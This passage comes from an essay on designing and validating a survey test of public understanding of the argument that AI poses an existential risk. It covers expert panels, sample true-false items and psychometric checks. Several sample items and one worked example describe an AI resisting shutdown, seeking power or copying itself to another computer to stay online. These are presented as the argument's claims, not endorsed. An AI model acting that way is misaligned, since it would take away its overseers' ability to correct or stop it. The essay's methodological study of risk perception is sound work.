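LePrevost and colleagues turned earlier findings about farmworkers' beliefs into a 19-item questionnaire and tested it on 43 people who teach farmworkers about pesticides. They removed an item about judging a pesticide's danger by whether it kills bugs, weeds or plant diseases after an entomologist pointed out that insecticides range from soap to a highly toxic chemical. The final version had an alpha of 0.78, above the usual minimum.

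However, some items asked how concerned people were, for example about having to visit an emergency room because of pesticides, and higher concern counted as thinking more like an expert. A teacher who took careful precautions and so had little to fear could score lower than a careless colleague who was worried. The high alpha does not rule this out. A test on AI risk should ask about worry in a separate part of the survey and give no points for it.

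### A panel from both sides

Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017) argue in *Informing public perceptions about climate change* that researchers have an ethical duty to consult experts with opposing views on contested subjects that involve people's values. They add that the experts' answers should be confidential, so that nobody has to worry about disagreeing with their colleagues.

A panel could have five people from each of the two camps that Field found when he grouped experts by their beliefs. One camp saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch it off. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

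The test's designers could use a Delphi study, in which ten experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. *How to Assess AI Literacy* cites a Delphi study that produced questions for testing non-experts' knowledge of AI. Before the first round, all ten experts should read the main texts from both sides of the debate, since many AI experts don't know the arguments for catastrophe well.

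The author should count the two camps separately. If an item needed the support of any eight of the ten experts, it could pass with all five worried experts but only three of the five sceptics in favour. Requiring four out of five in each camp would prevent this and would let few items through by luck. If everyone tossed a coin on a true-false item, the chance that at least four of the five people in one camp chose "true" would be 6/32. The chance that at least four in each camp chose the same answer, whether "true" or "false", would be 2 × (6/32)², or about 7 percent.

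If the camps can't agree on an item even after rewording it, the author should drop it, though this may leave out some of the most interesting points in the debate.

### Ten sample items

The items below are illustrations. Nobody has validated them, and a panel might well reject some. The four steps of the argument are AI that outperforms people, goals that nobody can check, reasons to seek power, and loss of control.

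In the last two columns, "alarm" means answering "true" to every statement that makes AI sound dangerous and "false" to those that make it sound safe. "Dismissal" means the reverse.

| | Statement | Key | Part tested | Alarm suggests | Dismissal suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person can argue that AI is an existential risk and still think that a catastrophe is unlikely. | True | What the claim says | False | True |
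| 2 | Those who argue that AI is an existential risk claim that engineers can't yet check reliably what goals an AI system will pursue in a new situation. | True | Step 2 | True | False |
| 3 | They claim that an AI system might resist shutdown because it could not finish its task once it was off. | True | Step 3 | True | False |
| 4 | They claim that AI systems will turn against people because they will come to hate them. | False | Step 3 | True | False |
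| 5 | They claim that AI systems will seek power because they will become conscious. | False | Step 3 | True | False |
| 6 | They claim that an AI system could do great harm without a robot body. | True | Step 4 | True | False |
| 7 | If AI progress stalls before AI outperforms people, as some critics expect, the argument no longer shows that people could lose control. | True | Objection to step 1 | False | True |
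| 8 | Critics who want governments to tackle AI's present harms first are saying that extinction by AI is impossible. | False | What critics say | False | True |
| 9 | If every AI system would seek power, it follows that one of them would succeed in taking control from people. | False | What follows from step 3 | True | False |
| 10 | If engineers could give AI systems exactly the goals they intended, it follows that nobody could use AI to cause a catastrophe. | False | What follows from denying step 2 | False | True |

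The statement about power-seeking is false because an AI could want power without being able to take it, so the conclusion also needs step 4. The last statement is false because a terrorist could intend a catastrophe.

Scorn for the other side can also lead people to the wrong answer. A sceptic who thinks worried people are fantasists may say they expect AI to hate us, though he doesn't expect that himself. A worried person who thinks critics are in denial may say the critics call extinction impossible. The table has no column for this, but both answers rightly lose a point because each person has misunderstood the other side.

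### Why the key needs balance

Suppose a test has ten true-false items, each an alarming claim about AI, and eight of the claims are true. A person who knows nothing about the subject would score 8 by marking every claim true and 2 by marking every claim false. If researchers gave the test to 100 such people, and the worried half marked every claim true while the unworried half marked every claim false, worry would predict the scores perfectly even though nobody understood the subject.

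With five true claims and five false ones, both would score 5. Balance also helps when people know some of the answers. Let *k* be the number of items that a person knows, and *p* the share of the remaining items on which their general attitude happens to give the right answer. Their score is

*k* + (10 − *k*) × *p*.

For two people who each know half the answers, with the items they know spread evenly over the test, this gives:

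| | Eight true, two false | Five true, five false |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, affirms every alarming claim | 8 | 5 |
| Knows nothing, denies every alarming claim | 2 | 5 |
| Knows half, affirms the rest | 9 | 7.5 on average |
| Knows half, denies the rest | 6 | 7.5 on average |

In the unbalanced version, the dismissive person who knows half the answers scores lower than the alarmed person who knows none.

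A total of 5 on the balanced test is still ambiguous, because a respondent could get it by always choosing the alarming answer, always choosing the dismissive one, or guessing. Scoring the two kinds of item separately would help tell these apart. Someone who always chooses the alarming answer gets five points on the items where it is right and none on the others, someone who always chooses the dismissive answer gets the opposite, and a guesser gets about half of each.

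The sample items are balanced in this way, since someone who always gives the alarmed answer and someone who always gives the dismissive answer would each score 5 points. "True" is the right answer to five of the items, so someone who tends to agree with every statement gains nothing. Equal counts aren't enough if the scoring gives some items more weight, as the two-parameter item-response model can. Under that model, the items that alarmed answers get right should carry about the same total weight as those that dismissive answers get right.

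The false statements about AI risk should be false because of what they say, like the ones about hatred and consciousness. Adding "not" or "never" to some statements would also balance the key, but people may overlook those words. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people use advice from AI, had one negative item on its eight-item AI-literacy scale, which asked people whether they were "never alert" to privacy and security problems when they used AI. After reverse-scoring, answers to it had a correlation of only 0.19 with the total for the other seven. Fifteen of the 121 participants strongly agreed with it. A few may really have paid no attention to privacy, but many probably overlooked the word "never".

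### Trying it out

Before a large survey, a few people should read the draft aloud and say what they are thinking as they answer. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom found misunderstandings this way in even simple questions. For example, some people living with someone of the opposite sex did not tick "married or living with a partner" because they thought "partner" implied a homosexual relationship. In a test about AI, people might take "goal" to mean a conscious wish and "control" to mean government regulation.

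The same interviews would show whether the items are too hard to read. Average literacy among American adults is between seventh- and ninth-grade level. The usual measure of difficulty, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, gives a school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

"An AI system could do great harm without a robot body" has 11 words and 16 syllables, so it reads at about a grade 6 level. Adding "Those who argue that AI is an existential risk claim that" to the front doubles both numbers and raises the level to about grade 10, which is too hard for many respondents. Printing that clause once, as the heading for a group of short statements, would be better.

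Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-false items to multiple choice, because a list of options is more likely to contain clues to the answer. They suggest following each item with a rating of how sure the person is, from 50 percent (just guessing) to 100 percent. For example, if the test includes the false statement that people worried about AI expect it to hate us, someone who answers "true" but is only 50 percent sure doesn't know what the argument says, while someone who is 100 percent sure has learned a false version of it. The ratings double the number of questions, but offering a "don't know" option instead would lead some people to skip items on which they had a weak belief. A "don't know" option is therefore more useful in an opinion poll, where weak beliefs can be mistaken for settled ones, than in a test of knowledge.

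Ten true-false items are too few to judge an individual's understanding. A person who guesses every answer has a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven right. With 40 items, the chance of getting at least 28 right by guessing is just under 1 percent. The survey should begin with an open question, such as "Why do some people think AI could cause human extinction?", so that respondents answer it before they can take ideas from the items. Two raters who don't know the respondent's opinions or score could mark the answers to this question.

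The next check is for differential item functioning, which means that people with the same overall ability but from different groups do differently on an item. The groups here are defined by party and by level of concern. Suppose 100 worried and 100 unworried people have the same score on the rest of the test, but 70 percent of the worried and 50 percent of the unworried get a particular item right. That 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The panel should then look for a reason before deleting the item. Its wording may favour worried people, or they may have read more about that point.

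If worried people do better on every item where the alarming answer is right, and unworried people do better on all the others, both groups are probably answering according to how they feel about AI. The wording of any one item is less likely to be the cause.

Three further checks would help show whether the test measures understanding:

- **Known groups.** People who have studied the debate should score well above the general public, whichever side they are on. If safety researchers did well but informed critics didn't, the test would be measuring agreement or membership of a community. LePrevost and colleagues tried their questionnaire only on people who taught the subject, so they could not make a comparison of this kind.
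- **Teaching.** A random half of a group would get a lesson on both sides of the argument, and the rest a lesson on something else. Scores should rise more in the first half, even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes. The lesson should not use the same sentences as the test.
- **General science scores.** Kahan's climate test had a correlation of 0.30 with general science comprehension, and something similar would be reasonable here. A correlation near zero would suggest that the items are unclear or too easy to guess.

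A very high correlation would be a problem too, because the test would add little to an ordinary science quiz. Random error weakens every correlation, so even a correlation well below 1 could be too high. If the new test had a reliability of 0.70, and the general science scale had the 0.83 that Kahan reported, the largest expected correlation would be √(0.70 × 0.83), or about 0.76. An observed correlation of 0.7 would therefore mean that the two tests were measuring almost the same ability.

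### What the results would look like

The test becomes useful when respondents also report how worried they are, their political party and their values in the same survey, because each explanation for why people say they are worried predicts a different combination of answers.

| If worry mostly reflects | Belief and score | Belief and identity | Where worried people lose points |
|---|---|---|---|
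| Grasp of the argument | Worried people score well, though informed critics may score as well | Little link among people with equal scores | Few items, of no particular kind |
| Group identity | Little link | Strong link, even among high scorers | No particular kind of item |
| Affective orientation | Little link if the key is balanced | A link only if groups feel differently about AI | Items where the alarming answer is wrong |
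| Trust in a source | Worried people know the conclusion but not the reasons | Worry follows the sources that each group trusts | The steps, and what follows from them |
| A non-attitude | Scores near chance | Little or no link | All kinds, with confidence near 50 percent |

In real results, some worried people and some unworried people would understand the argument, and a simple correlation between worry and score could hide this. Suppose that 500 people in a sample of 1,000 are worried, and that 100 of the worried people and 100 of the unworried people understand the argument. The correlation between worry and understanding is then zero, and a journalist might conclude that fear of AI has nothing to do with knowledge. Yet one in five worried people understands the argument, and some of them may well be worried because of it. Researchers should therefore report the share of each group that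 passes the test, and can add the correlation.

Even a person with a perfect score may be worried for reasons other than the argument. She may have joined a group that fears AI and learned its arguments afterwards. The test alone can't show whether the argument caused her worry, so the proposed experiment on persuasion also gives people a strong objection.

### Objections to such a test

A person could pass the attributed items by remembering a few isolated facts, such as that worried people don't expect AI to hate us. Items that apply the argument to a new case would make this harder, because people couldn't have memorised the answer. One such item could be "An AI system's only task is to keep a website online. According to the argument, why might it copy itself to a second computer?" The right option would be that the site could then stay up if someone switched off the first computer, and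 a wrong one would be that the system is afraid to die. An item like this would stop being new once people started to share it.

The author's own opinion could also bias the test, because the panel checks the answers but she chooses what to ask. She might give one side its best arguments and the other side its worst. One check would be to show the items to 50 people who don't know her and ask them to guess whether she is worried about AI. If her opinion didn't show in the items, about half would guess right, with a margin of error of 14 points. If 35 or more guessed right, she should ask someone from the other side to write new items.

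Items about AI also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute says on its page that most people on record as worrying about superhuman AI think it is at least decades away. An item based on that claim would need checking now. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, over a decade before forecasters predicted. Items about how the argument works should last longer than items about dates or current systems' abilities. The panel could review the test every year and replace expired items, but keep a core unchanged so researchers can compare scores over time.

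The test might spread the errors it is meant to detect. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that people who repeatedly see false statements in a test may later remember them as true, and they suggest giving feedback before people leave. But Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin cite evidence that leaflets setting out "myths" beside "facts" make people more likely to remember the myths than leaflets giving only the facts do. The feedback should therefore be a short, correct account of both sides, with no list of the respondent's mistakes.

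A low score doesn't make someone's belief unreasonable. Kahan argues in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that citizens can take a meaningful part in decisions about the climate without knowing as much as a well-educated high school student, as long as they recognise what the best evidence means in practice. This is harder with AI, because experts disagree about what the evidence means and citizens have to decide which of them to trust. But the difficulty is no greater for people who trust the worried experts than for people who trust the sceptics. A politician who wanted to dismiss voters' fears because few worried people had passed the test would first need to check how many unworried people had passed.
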